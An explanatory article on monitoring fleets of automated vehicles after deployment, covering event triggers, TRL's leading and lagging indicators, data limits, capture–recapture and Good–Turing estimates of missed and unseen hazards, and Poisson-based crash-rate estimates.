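# Monitoring fleets of automated vehicles to estimate their risk after deployment

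## Why a vehicle's risk is re-estimated after deployment

Fleet monitoring of automated vehicles means collecting records from cars that run the same driving software and combining them into a continually updated estimate of how much harm the software is likely to cause. Before release, the manufacturer makes a first estimate from tests, simulation and engineering analysis. Monitoring then compares that estimate with what happens on public roads. If the results are bad enough, the manufacturer may change the software or restrict where the cars drive themselves.

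A car might be driving itself through a motorway traffic jam when low sun near a bridge washes out its camera image. The car warns the person behind the wheel to take over, gets no response, and brakes to a halt in its lane. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop or other fallback used when the system cannot continue safely. An event trigger, a rule in the vehicle that saves or sends detailed data when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, selects the data from the seconds around the stop. The car sends this data to the manufacturer's server with its location and software version.

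One stop is weak evidence that the estimate made at release was wrong, because the manufacturer expected some. But suppose the estimate assumed one such stop per 10,000 miles, and in a month the fleet drives 20,000 miles on the approach to the bridge and stops eleven times instead of the expected two. A car standing still on a motorway is easy to hit from behind, so with more than five times the expected stops, the estimated risk of a rear-end collision on that stretch rises by about the same factor, unless there is reason to think these stops are less dangerous than those the analysts assumed.

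BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, with criteria for an immediate shutdown in any area where these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly. They warn that their examples sacrifice some realism for clarity. They also report that the fleet is performing within expected norms, but they give no figures.

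### The system and its residual risk

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, within stated limits, while engaged. Driver assistance performs only part of that task. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), sets out the usual scale from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver watches the road and must step in. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, and a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system, such as the one in a driverless taxi, handles this fallback itself, so it doesn't need a person to take over.

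In fleet data from assisted driving, the crash rate reflects both the car and the driver, because the driver corrects many of the system's errors. Werling and colleagues use lane keeping to show how much this correction relaxes the target failure rate. With a driver in control, a failure every 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a manufacturer can demonstrate that rate in ordinary field tests. Without an attentive driver, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures is far too low to measure with test drives.

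Every automated driving system (ADS) below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Some risk always remains within the ODD after design, testing and approval, and this is called residual risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. A developer can study a single scenario on a test track, for instance by moving a dummy pedestrian out from behind a van at a range of speeds. Fleet monitoring is mostly used to estimate the average risk, which also depends on how often real pedestrians step out like this and on everything else that the track test left out.

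Manufacturers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a draft United Nations regulation, links the safety case closely to monitoring in service. The two are linked because a safety case contains claims about traffic and the system that may be false or become false. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats field evidence as the main source of improvements to the argument after release.

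Several other activities use some of the same data as fleet monitoring. On-board fault detection works within seconds inside one vehicle, for example by detecting that ice has blocked a sensor and starting the fallback, so it cannot show that stops cluster at one bridge. In remote assistance, a person in an operations centre helps one vehicle out of one situation. Crash investigation traces a single serious event back to its causes. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a framework from a British transport research organisation, sets separate reporting channels. An injury collision goes to the regulator at once and sets off a coordinated response with police and independent investigators, while most other monitoring data arrive in periodic reports. Fleet monitoring can count sensor faults, calls for help and crashes, but it also needs data on the miles or hours in which none of them happened.

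### What identical software changes

Cars that run the same software version tend to respond in the same way to the same inputs, so how one car performs is evidence about all of them. By contrast, an insurer learns almost nothing about other drivers when one person misjudges a merge. A thousand cars that each drive 50 miles a day cover 50,000 miles daily. An error that occurs once in 100,000 miles would happen on average every two days in that fleet, but only about every five and a half years in a single car.

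Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a defect in one car is present in all of them. If a city introduces a new kind of temporary road sign that the software misreads, a thousand cars become dangerous near that sign at the same time, whereas one human driver's error does not spread to other drivers in this way.

The evidence applies only imperfectly to other cars and conditions, though. Sensors get dirty and drift out of alignment in some cars but not others, and a million miles on dry roads are weak evidence about a car's risk in snow.

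### Hazards without a malfunction

The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and assumes that the function as specified is safe. ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior that occurs without a malfunction. In an example ISO gives from driver assistance, a car's automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Every component may be working as built, but the recognition is not good enough for that sign in that setting.

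Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers can analyse a known hazardous scenario and modify the system. For unknown ones, they have to show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk is low enough. A list of solved problems does not show this, however long it is, because one common scenario that nobody thought of can add more risk than a thousand rare ones.

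Clause 13, which ISO's foreword lists among the main changes in the 2022 edition, therefore requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the risk evaluation may need reopening because new hazards or triggering conditions come to light, or because an assumption about the environment or traffic rules no longer holds. They list the kinds of event that an on-board recorder can capture:

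- emergency reactions by the system
- unexpected takeovers by the driver
- situations that ended in a minimal risk condition, such as a stop.

Only customers' cars can supply these. Betschinske and colleagues mention another task under clause 13, checking the accuracy of the residual-risk estimate made at release.

All this should be settled before deployment because a car can send only what its maker equipped it to record, and nobody can check an estimate that was never written down. The United Nations regulation that UN News (2026) described in June also requires manufacturers to monitor the performance of automated driving systems continuously after deployment.

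### The argument for monitored deployment

Clause 13 prepares developers for surprises after release. Some researchers go further and make monitoring part of the justification for releasing a system at all. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Testing before release cannot settle the risk of rare events.
2. Deployment yields the missing evidence.
3. Monitoring can catch a dangerous system before it does much harm.
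4. So a developer may release a system before there is statistical proof that it is safe enough.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020), in *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and put the argument into an approval procedure. A company applies, an independent assessor runs and checks tests, and a public authority decides. A vehicle that passes may drive on public roads on condition that the company monitors it continuously and uploads detailed driving data. The authority can then keep watching safety, and the assessor can find tests that were missing or that changes in traffic have made necessary. An imperfect assessment method, in their view, should not keep a vehicle off the market if it has tested safe in all currently known conditions.

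*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) addresses a circular problem in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. The usual target is a positive risk balance, which means that the system causes less harm than comparable human drivers. Koopman and Wagner's "positive trust balance" requires a reasonable expectation, rather than proof, that the system will meet this target at release, based on rigorous engineering and as much validation as is practicable. After release, the developer has a stricter duty to use field data to narrow the uncertainty and to fix problems. Others can rely on the developer to do this only if it has a strong and transparent safety culture.

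Testing before deployment can miss rare events that a fleet will later meet. Koopman and Wagner imagine a generous test campaign with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulation, and 10 million miles of road tests. If a kind of event occurs at random, on average once in 100 million miles, the recorded data has about a 37% chance of missing it and the road tests about a 90% chance. If there are fifty such kinds of event, a deployed fleet will meet one of them about every two million miles. Proving statistically that the fatality rate is low would probably take billions of miles of road testing, and the developer would have to start again after each substantial software update.

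Werling and colleagues accept this for a system tested as a black box, but they think engineers who know the system's structure can estimate its risk from much less data. In their example, three sensors look for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the combined system should fail about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting that estimate with black-box testing would take around 100,000 encounters.

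This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If some shared condition, such as heavy spray, makes two sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters include no such joint failure. Knowing the system's structure therefore reduces the amount of missing evidence, but part of the gap is now covered by the assumption of independence, which field data can test. Betschinske and colleagues, who use an emergency braking system as their example, reviewed methods for reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

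Deployment at scale supplies the missing evidence. A pilot of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year takes 20 years to reach 100 million miles, while 10,000 cars get there in about ten weeks. But those miles also expose the public to risk, so measuring rare crashes quickly requires deploying a large fleet while its safety is still in doubt. Total mileage also overstates the evidence if the cars keep to easy roads or the software changes halfway through. And a car may leave no useful record of a hazard that its sensors missed.

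The case for deploying a system of uncertain safety depends mostly on whether monitoring can catch harm early. Suppose engineers see an 80% chance that a new system has half the fatality rate of human drivers and a 20% chance that it has twice that rate. Its expected rate is 0.8 of the human rate, so deploying it should save lives on average. Suppose also that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and that the fleet will drive a billion miles. In the bad case, the fleet would kill 20 people where human drivers would have killed 10. If the company discovers the problem after 100 million miles and withdraws the cars, the expected toll is 2 deaths, compared with 1 for human drivers over the same distance.

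Two deaths would not be enough to reveal the problem, because a system exactly as safe as human drivers would produce two or more deaths over that distance about one time in four. Koopman and Wagner therefore want developers to act on near misses and other safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to claims in the safety case. If near misses greatly outnumber crashes, correcting the causes of near misses can build confidence faster than losses accumulate. This works only where near misses and crashes have common causes, and the first sign of a defect may still be a fatal crash.

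Someone must also be willing to act. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) counts the ability to ground the fleet in severe cases as part of a good safety culture, but the company that would order the grounding would also lose revenue. Setting shutdown criteria in advance, as in the BMW example, gives this conflict of interest less influence over the decision.

The facts alone do not justify releasing the fleet. In the example, there is still a one in five chance that the fleet is worse than human drivers, and monitoring cannot determine whether that is tolerable on the first day. ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts, so the public and its authorities should judge it along with engineers. A developer could also abuse the argument by testing less and promising to repair more. Koopman and Wagner explicitly state that planned updates do not excuse low validation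 goals at the start.

### The objection from consent

Unlike a passenger, a cyclist riding beside an automated car has not chosen to take part in its deployment. Under monitored deployment, she still helps produce the evidence that the developer lacked at release, and if the system turns out to be worse than a human driver, her injuries may be part of that evidence. A lower average risk does not answer her objection, because passengers could benefit while the risk to cyclists rises. Koopman and Wagner touch on this when they ask that risk targets consider whether vulnerable road users face increased risk.

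The natural reply is that nobody on a public road consents to each of the risks there. Public authorities accept those risks on everyone's behalf. For example, states license teenagers after a brief test, relying on long experience with how people learn to drive and on compulsory insurance, and cyclists cannot veto the decision. If the new system really is safer, delaying it also harms people, including cyclists.

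The comparison with teenagers is weaker than it looks, because a novice's bad habits stay in one car and authorities have no comparable experience with software. Still, the reply seems to justify a limited form of monitored deployment. In this form, a public authority sets the terms, the system is expected to pose no more risk to cyclists and pedestrians than the human drivers it replaces, and the fleet stays small while the uncertainty is large. The reply does not justify deployment by a company that decides alone and keeps the data to itself. The TNO procedure comes closer to the limited form, since an authority decides whether to approve a vehicle and can attach conditions. For example, a vehicle that fails only its low-light tests might be allowed to drive only between sunrise and sunset.

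## What vehicles record, send and miss

An authority can make monitoring a condition of approval, but the risk estimate will depend on which events the cars detect, save and send. Sensors produce far more data than a mobile network can carry, so software in each car must select what to keep, usually within seconds and before anyone knows whether the data will matter.

### From the road to the server

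Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard for a cyclist. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) pick up the scene, and perception software turns their signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Other instruments measure the taxi's speed, steering and deceleration. The taxi keeps the last half-minute of these data in temporary memory, continually overwriting the oldest data with new.

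An automated taxi checks many times a second whether quantities such as its deceleration have passed set thresholds. If deceleration passes, say, 6 m/s², an event trigger fires. The taxi then copies the recent data in its temporary memory to permanent storage and adds the next few seconds, so the clip includes the approach as well as the braking. Engineers need the approach to judge whether the taxi reacted late or a cyclist swerved.

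When a trigger fires, an automated taxi sends a short message over the mobile network with the time, the place and the type of trigger. It can upload the bulky sensor data later, when it is back at its depot. A privately owned car has no depot, so its maker depends on mobile data or the owner's home network and has reason to request fewer and smaller clips.

The server then matches the event to the car's software version, map and location, and checks whether the ADS was engaged. Errors in this step distort the estimate even when every clip arrives. If an update reaches half the fleet and doubles those cars' rate of hard braking, but the server records the whole fleet's events and miles under the new version, the increase appears to be 50% instead of 100%.

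Finally, software groups similar clips and discards obvious false alarms, such as a jolt from a speed bump. People review the rest and label the cause, but they miss things too. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a program that searches labelled driving data for objects that human labellers missed. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, a manual search found errors in 32 of 46 scenes, and in each of those 32, Fixy's ten most suspicious candidates included a real error. Many of the missed objects were close to the recording car and clearly visible. The labellers were preparing training data rather than reviewing fleet events, but a reviewer with hundreds of clips could easily make the same mistake.

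### Why uneventful driving matters too

Analysts can count events from triggered clips, but to calculate a rate they also need the exposure, meaning the miles, hours or encounters in which an event could have occurred. Miles are easy to collect because each car can report how far it drove with the ADS engaged. Encounters are harder to count because most don't set off a trigger.

Betschinske and colleagues set out a calculation from ISO 21448 that shows why encounters matter. It splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour, such as detecting an obstacle too late, into two factors:

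rate of hazardous behaviour = frequency of the triggering condition × probability of the behaviour under that condition

The triggering condition is something on the road, such as an object in the lane, and is separate from the event triggers that save data. If cars encounter an object in their lane once in 1,000 miles and detect one such object in 10,000 too late, they make this error once in 10 million miles. If the fleet uploads only the late detections, the data omit the 9,999 objects detected in time. When late detections double after a move to a new city, the operator cannot tell from these data whether the streets there have more debris or the software detects it less reliably.

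Analysts can estimate the two factors separately, for instance by taking the frequency from ordinary driving and the probability from tests, but the uncertainties add up. If they have 97.5% confidence in their estimate of each factor, they can have at least 95% confidence in the product.

Randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving also provide a weak check on the triggers. Suppose reviewers watch 1,000 one-minute clips, recorded at an average of 30 mph, and find no event that the triggers missed. The clips cover 500 miles, so at 95% confidence the triggers could still be missing an event as often as every 170 miles or so. Such a review might expose a trigger that fails whenever it rains, but it could easily overlook failures that happen once in 10,000 miles.

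Engineers can learn more with the same effort by sampling risky places more heavily. They might keep one minute in 100 near pedestrian crossings and one in 10,000 elsewhere. Each one-minute clip from near a crossing must then count as 100 minutes of driving, and each other clip as 10,000. Without these weights, driving near crossings would seem a hundred times more common, relative to driving elsewhere, than it is.

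### TRL's triggers and what they cover

TRL proposed a concrete set of triggers to the UK's Department for Transport in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022). Perren and colleagues had in mind a driverless pod or shuttle that travels at up to 20 mph on a fixed route or within a fixed area, but they meant the framework to extend to other vehicles. TRL's companion document, *Minimum Dataset Specification*, covers the data and thresholds for the individual measures.

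Each trigger combines data, a metric and a threshold. The data might be the positions and speeds of the shuttle and a car ahead. The shuttle uses these to calculate a threat metric, which measures how close the situation is to a collision. Time to collision, for example, is the number of seconds until the two would collide if neither changed course or speed. Perren and colleagues say a threshold of about 1.5 seconds would suit a junction, but note that the values recommended in the research literature vary by setting.

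TRL divides its measures into lagging indicators, which measure harm that has occurred, and leading indicators, which are supposed to signal higher risk before harm occurs. Its lagging indicators also include events that may not have hurt anyone, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre or a disabled sensor.

Perren and colleagues looked for gaps by starting from hazards, such as a collision with another vehicle, and working back through the causes. A rear collision, for instance, could be traced to insufficient distance, and that to a perception failure. They identified 366 hazardous events for the lagging measures and 330 for the leading ones. For each event, they asked whether a measure could credibly detect it.

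| Lagging measure | Share of 366 events | Leading measure | Share of 330 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-up of occupant protection systems | 81% | Close proximity to another object | 67% |
| Very close proximity to another object | 66% | Exit from the ODD | 67% |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | 59% | Early activation of safety systems, such as a collision warning | 58% |
| Sensor or control fault | 57% | Abrupt change in acceleration or braking | 47% |
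| Vehicle motion outside the expected range | 24% | Abrupt change in sideways acceleration | 43% |
| Impact on the battery or underside | 17% | Recognition of a hazard and reaction to it | 38% |
| Impact with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user | 9% | Speed too high for the situation | 9% |
| Wake-up of roll-over protection | 6% | Speed above the legal limit | 7% |
| Door release in motion | under 1% | | |

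The lagging list also contains emergency overrides by a passenger or remote operator, for which Perren and colleagues give no share.

At least one lagging measure could credibly detect each of the 366 events. The leading measures left 19 of the 330 uncovered, all of them near collisions in which perception had failed. Real monitoring would do worse than both results suggest, because the analysis only tested whether detection was possible. For example, a shuttle that bumps a parked car at walking pace may not activate its airbag system, even though a harder impact in the same place would. The shares also don't account for how often each event happens. The 19 events are about 6% of the list but could make up a much larger part of the near collisions on a real street.

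Traffic violations pose a similar problem. TRL reviewed 165 rules of the British Highway Code that apply to such shuttles and concluded that metrics and thresholds could monitor compliance with 149 of them. But an automated vehicle should never knowingly break a rule, so Perren and colleagues expect that it cannot directly detect its own violations. For example, a shuttle that misreads a 10 mph sign as 20 mph will not detect that it is speeding when it drives at 15 mph.

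To address these gaps, TRL's *Outcome reporting*, another part of the same project, recommends that the regulator combine leading and lagging indicators. It describes a single measure based on traffic safety statistics as insufficient.

### Recorders, logs and shadow mode

A crash recorder saves data about speed, braking and seat belts for a few seconds around an impact. This helps investigators reconstruct the collision, but the recorder does not record earlier near misses.

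An automated-driving event log records changes in who or what was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires one called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. According to Perren and colleagues, the log has an entry for each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each entry contains a reason and a time accurate to one second. A car at 60 km/h travels 17 metres in one second, so the log alone may not show whether a driver took over just before or just after braking began. It also doesn't describe the surrounding traffic. Perren and colleagues add that the design assumes a single automated mode that is either on or off. The log would therefore not distinguish a shuttle driving alone from one with a remote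 operator helping to watch its surroundings.

Continuous fleet logs record data in little detail. TRL's proposed set includes position, speed, acceleration and the distance to nearby objects, plus changes of state such as the wipers coming on. These logs matter most when the vehicle didn't detect an event. If a pedestrian complains three weeks later, the recording in temporary memory will be gone, but the continuous log can still show that a shuttle passed that corner at that minute without slowing down. Perren and colleagues recommend continuous logging but let the manufacturer decide how much to record, weighing storage costs against the risk of having no evidence.

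In shadow mode, software makes decisions that the car records but does not carry out, so a manufacturer can try the software in real traffic without exposing anyone to those decisions. For example, it might install a new version of its driving software in cars that people drive. If the software would have braked for a shape at the roadside that the driver passed safely, the disagreement can serve as an event trigger, and the clip may show a false alarm.

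When an automated driving system runs in shadow mode while a human drives, the recording stops being a fair test soon after the system's choices differ from the driver's. If the system would have braked but the driver kept going, the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have hit the braking car. Shadow miles therefore don't belong in the system's mileage. Comparing two versions of the software is a weaker test still, because they may share a perception system, and if neither detects a pedestrian, both will treat the road as clear.

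### Limits on sending and keeping data

Suppose a car's sensors produce one gigabyte a second and its mobile connection uploads 10 megabits a second. An hour of uploading then sends about four and a half seconds of raw data. Compression helps, and so does sending the list of detected objects instead of the images. The object list takes the least bandwidth, but a reviewer who has only that list cannot see what the software left out of it.

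Clips also show faces, number plates and the places where passengers live. Protecting people's privacy can remove evidence. Blurring a pedestrian's face hides whether she was looking at the car, and if clips are deleted after a few days, nobody can check them when a complaint comes in late.

The central server is an obvious target for attackers. NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a security assessment by European Union member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists 107 risks and ranks 14 as top risks. It treats cloud and back-end systems as critical because attackers typically get in through them and they hold a lot of sensitive data. The group worries about manipulation as well as theft, and manipulation may be worse for fleet monitoring. An intruder who deletes 30 of 100 recorded events cuts the estimated rate by 30% without needing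 access to any vehicle.

### Events the vehicle does not notice

A shuttle passes half a metre from a pedestrian at night without detecting her. The proximity trigger doesn't fire, because it only measures the distance to objects the perception system has detected. The shuttle doesn't brake or swerve, so no trigger for abrupt motion fires either. The continuous log for that minute looks the same as it would on an empty street.

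*Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that test drivers notice false detections more easily than missed objects, because the car often stops or swerves for a phantom object. At the time, little work had gone into finding missed objects automatically. Fleet data have the same bias, which can mislead engineers. If they require stronger evidence before the software brakes, phantom braking becomes rarer but missed pedestrians become more common, so the number of recorded events falls while the risk may be rising.

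A vehicle can find some of these errors with internal checks. Perren and colleagues suggest triggers for objects that appear and disappear, change type rapidly or seem to move along impossible paths. *Failing to Learn* uses paired cameras and images taken in quick succession. A cyclist who is detected in one camera but not the other, or who disappears for three frames and comes back, was probably there all along.

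Checks inside the vehicle can miss errors, though. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), which discusses using a second, simpler perception system to monitor the main one, acknowledges that such a monitor can detect only some of the main system's errors. Calls for remote help don't solve this, because the vehicle must first detect that it needs help. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

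Other vehicles may record events that an automated vehicle misses. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) uses Waymo cars' recordings of encounters between other road users nearby. Its measures of surprise compare what a road user does with what a model predicted, and they identify events such as a car suddenly cutting in front of another. In principle, they could also identify a driver swerving to avoid an automated car that detected nothing unusual. But if the recording car runs the same perception software, it may miss the event too.

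When a vehicle fails completely to detect an object, evidence has to come from outside the vehicle, and Perren and colleagues describe three sources:

- Staff inspect the vehicle every day. A new dent may mean a collision that the vehicle missed, and they can search the data recorded since the last inspection.
- Members of the public report dangerous driving through a telephone line or website.
- Police forward witness statements, collision reports and images from traffic cameras.

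None of these methods is complete. A daily inspection won't reveal a wheel that rolled over someone's foot without leaving a dent, or a near miss, which causes no damage. It also needs an operator with staff, so it isn't suited to private cars. Perren and colleagues expect that a public hotline could bring in many irrelevant reports.

A vehicle that fails to detect a collision may keep driving with an injured person beside or under it. Perren and colleagues therefore recommend that developers treat collision detection as a safety goal of its own.

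### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Comparing two incomplete lists of events can show roughly how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, known as capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many in a second catch are already marked.

Suppose a fleet's triggers find 80 close passes of pedestrians in one district in a month. An outside source, such as roadside cameras, finds 50, and 40 events are on both lists. Of the 50 events that the cameras found, the fleet had found 40, or 80%. If the fleet finds 80% of all the events, its own 80 must come from a total of 100:

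estimated total = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

Together, the lists contain 90 different events, so about ten more are on neither list. Because these numbers are small, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of nearly ten in either direction.

The calculation assumes that an event's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. This is often false on the road. Darkness, for example, hides pedestrians from both the cars' cameras and the roadside cameras. If 60 further close passes happened on unlit streets and neither source recorded them, the three counts would still be 80, 50 and 40, and the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 160, and an analyst could not detect the error from the two lists alone.

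Severity causes the same problem because a violent collision activates the airbag system and brings the police, while a light scrape may do neither. Severe cases are therefore overrepresented among the events found in both sources, which makes each source look more complete than it is. Analysts can reduce this error by estimating severe and minor events separately, or daytime and nighttime events, as long as each group has enough cases. They can also look for a second source that fails for different reasons, such as hospital injury records, which do not depend on street lighting but contain no near misses.

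The estimate can also be too high. People may be more likely to call a hotline when a car failed to stop, and the car's own triggers tend to miss these cases. The two sources then share fewer events than they would by chance. Poor record-keeping also raises the estimate. If analysts fail to match 8 of the 40 shared events because witnesses got the time wrong, the estimate rises from 100 to 125.

### Hazards of a kind not yet seen

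Capture–recapture estimates how many events are missing from the lists. A developer also wants to know how many kinds of hazard its fleet has not yet encountered, because nobody has tested the software against them.

Statisticians first took up this problem with animal species. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Fisher, Corbet and Williams found that the species seen only once or a few times give information about those not seen at all. It also warns that many species may remain undiscovered after the number of known species levels off. Similarly, a developer whose reviewers report fewer new hazards each month may still have many left to find.

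The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose reviewers sort 500 events into kinds, and 30 of the events are the only one of their kind. The estimated probability that the next event will be of a new kind is

30 / 500 = 6%

To see why, we can pick one of the 500 events at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. The chance that its kind is missing from the other 499 is exactly 30 in 500. If the fleet drove five million miles to collect these events, we should expect a new kind of event about once every 170,000 miles.

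Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, also describe the Good–Toulmin estimate, a related formula for the number of new kinds that further data will reveal. Suppose the 500 events included 30 kinds seen once, 12 seen twice, six seen three times and four seen four times. For another 250 events, half as many as before, the formula multiplies these counts by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. This gives 15 − 3 + 0.75 − 0.25, or about 12 new kinds if the later terms are small. The formula works well until there are as many new data as old, but can become unstable beyond that, so 500 events give little information about the next 5,000.

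Both estimates are less reliable with small samples. Vipulanandan and colleagues construct an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which came up only once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning was 3 in 15, or 20%. The true value was 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning that came up only once would have moved the estimate by almost seven percentage points. Dividing a fleet's 500 events by software version, city and weather soon produces groups of about 15.

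The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers sort events. If they put "pedestrian with umbrella" and "pedestrian with suitcase" into separate kinds, more kinds will have only one event, and the estimate will rise without any change on the road. Software fixes also distort the estimate. If engineers fix every fault after it first appears, each kind stays at one event, and the estimated share of new kinds climbs towards 100%, however rare new hazards have become. To avoid this, reviewers could count kinds of road situation, including those the software now handles well.

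Even a sound estimate of 6% covers only how often new kinds of event occur, not how much harm they do. The new kinds may all be trivial, or one may be lethal. The estimate also covers only events that could have entered the data. If the cars never perceive people lying in the road, encounters with them will be missing from the 500 events, and the formula cannot correct for that.

Researchers have applied these methods to software before. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to machine-learning systems in use, with data from sensing devices instead of cars, and notes that others have seldom connected the approach explicitly to deployment risk. It estimates how much of a system's future operation will fall into conditions with fewer examples than a minimum the developer chooses. This suits driving better than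 the original Good–Turing focus on conditions never seen, since a single encounter with a snowstorm is hardly better than none.

### The heavy tail

The number of unseen hazards matters for automated driving. In *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) describe a "long-tail challenge", in which a vehicle has to handle seemingly endless improbable situations. They see this challenge as a critical bottleneck to reaching human-level safety.

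Koopman has for years been pessimistic about making automated vehicles safe by driving them and fixing the failures that occur. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. In such a distribution, huge numbers of rare situations each contribute almost nothing to the risk but together contribute a lot.

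Fixing each kind of surprise after it first occurs lowers the rate of surprises much faster when there are few kinds than when there are many rarer ones. Two imaginary fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once in two million miles at first, and their engineers permanently fix each kind after seeing it once. The first fleet faces the same hazards as the deployed fleet in the earlier example, 50 kinds of event that each occur once in 100 million miles. The second faces 50,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 billion miles. After 100 million miles, the first fleet has met and fixed about 32 of its 50 kinds, and its rate of surprises has dropped by 63%. The second has met and fixed about 50 of its 50,000 kinds, and its rate has dropped by 0.1%.

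The two fleets start with the same event rate, so a developer cannot tell from that rate which kind of fleet it has. The Good–Turing estimate can help. After 100 million miles without any fixes, about 37% of the first fleet's next surprises would be of a new kind, compared with almost all of the second fleet's.

In a recent essay, Koopman applies the argument to robotaxis. He compares training data to a record of a million lottery tickets, which probably doesn't include the grand prize that people play for. Many surprises are also unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let her cross if she wants to, and then drive on. When a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until he turns the sign around. A developer can easily collect examples of people, poles and signs without recording this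 difference. Companies will run into more such cases as they add cars and cities. Koopman thinks reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all.

Koopman argues from experience and recent incidents more than from measurement. He doesn't estimate how heavy the tail is, and the companies hold the data needed to do so. His comparison of the two fleets also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If learning about one unusual pedestrian helps the software recognise others, the risk will fall faster than in the second fleet. Koopman doubts that retraining is so reliable, and points to reports that Waymo's cars kept having trouble with school buses after an attempt to teach the cars to handle them.

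Developers can also search for rare hazards in simulation. *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, by Smith, describes how Kodiak, a self-driving truck developer, uses a program that feeds realistic errors into its simulated driving software and adjusts them to try to cause a collision. The program revealed that the perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Smith estimates that this would have taken tens of thousands of miles of real driving to occur even once, but a fleet of a thousand cars covers that distance in about a day. The example therefore supports simulation as a way to find faults before release, but it is weaker evidence that simulation can find hazards so rare that a whole fleet would take years to encounter them.

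## Estimating a crash rate from fleet mileage

Crashes are much rarer than surprises on the road, but they are harder to overlook, so most public estimates of a fleet's risk start from them. An analyst divides the number of crashes by the miles driven to get a rate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes both figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and about 183 of their crashes had led to a reported injury, a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

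With different luck, the same cars on the same roads might have had 170 such crashes, or 200. The usual model for this kind of luck is the Poisson distribution. A fleet with a true rate of λ crashes per mile that drives n miles will have λn crashes on average, and the probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

The model assumes that crashes occur independently and that the rate stays the same over all the miles. The rate can stay the same even if rain is riskier than sunshine, provided the share of driving in rain doesn't change. A software update halfway through the period may change it. Crashes are not independent if, for example, five cars drive into the same flooded underpass in one evening, and counts that include such clusters vary more than the formula predicts.

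For a fleet with more than about 30 crashes, the margin of error on the crash rate at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, where k is the number of crashes. For 183 crashes that is 14%, and a fleet has to drive four times as far to halve it.

### What a fleet without a death can show

If a fleet has had no fatal crashes, its estimated rate is zero, which nobody should believe. An upper limit is more useful. The Poisson probability of no events is e^(−λn), and setting this to 5% gives

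λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n events per mile, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without one. Three million miles without a death therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one death per million miles.

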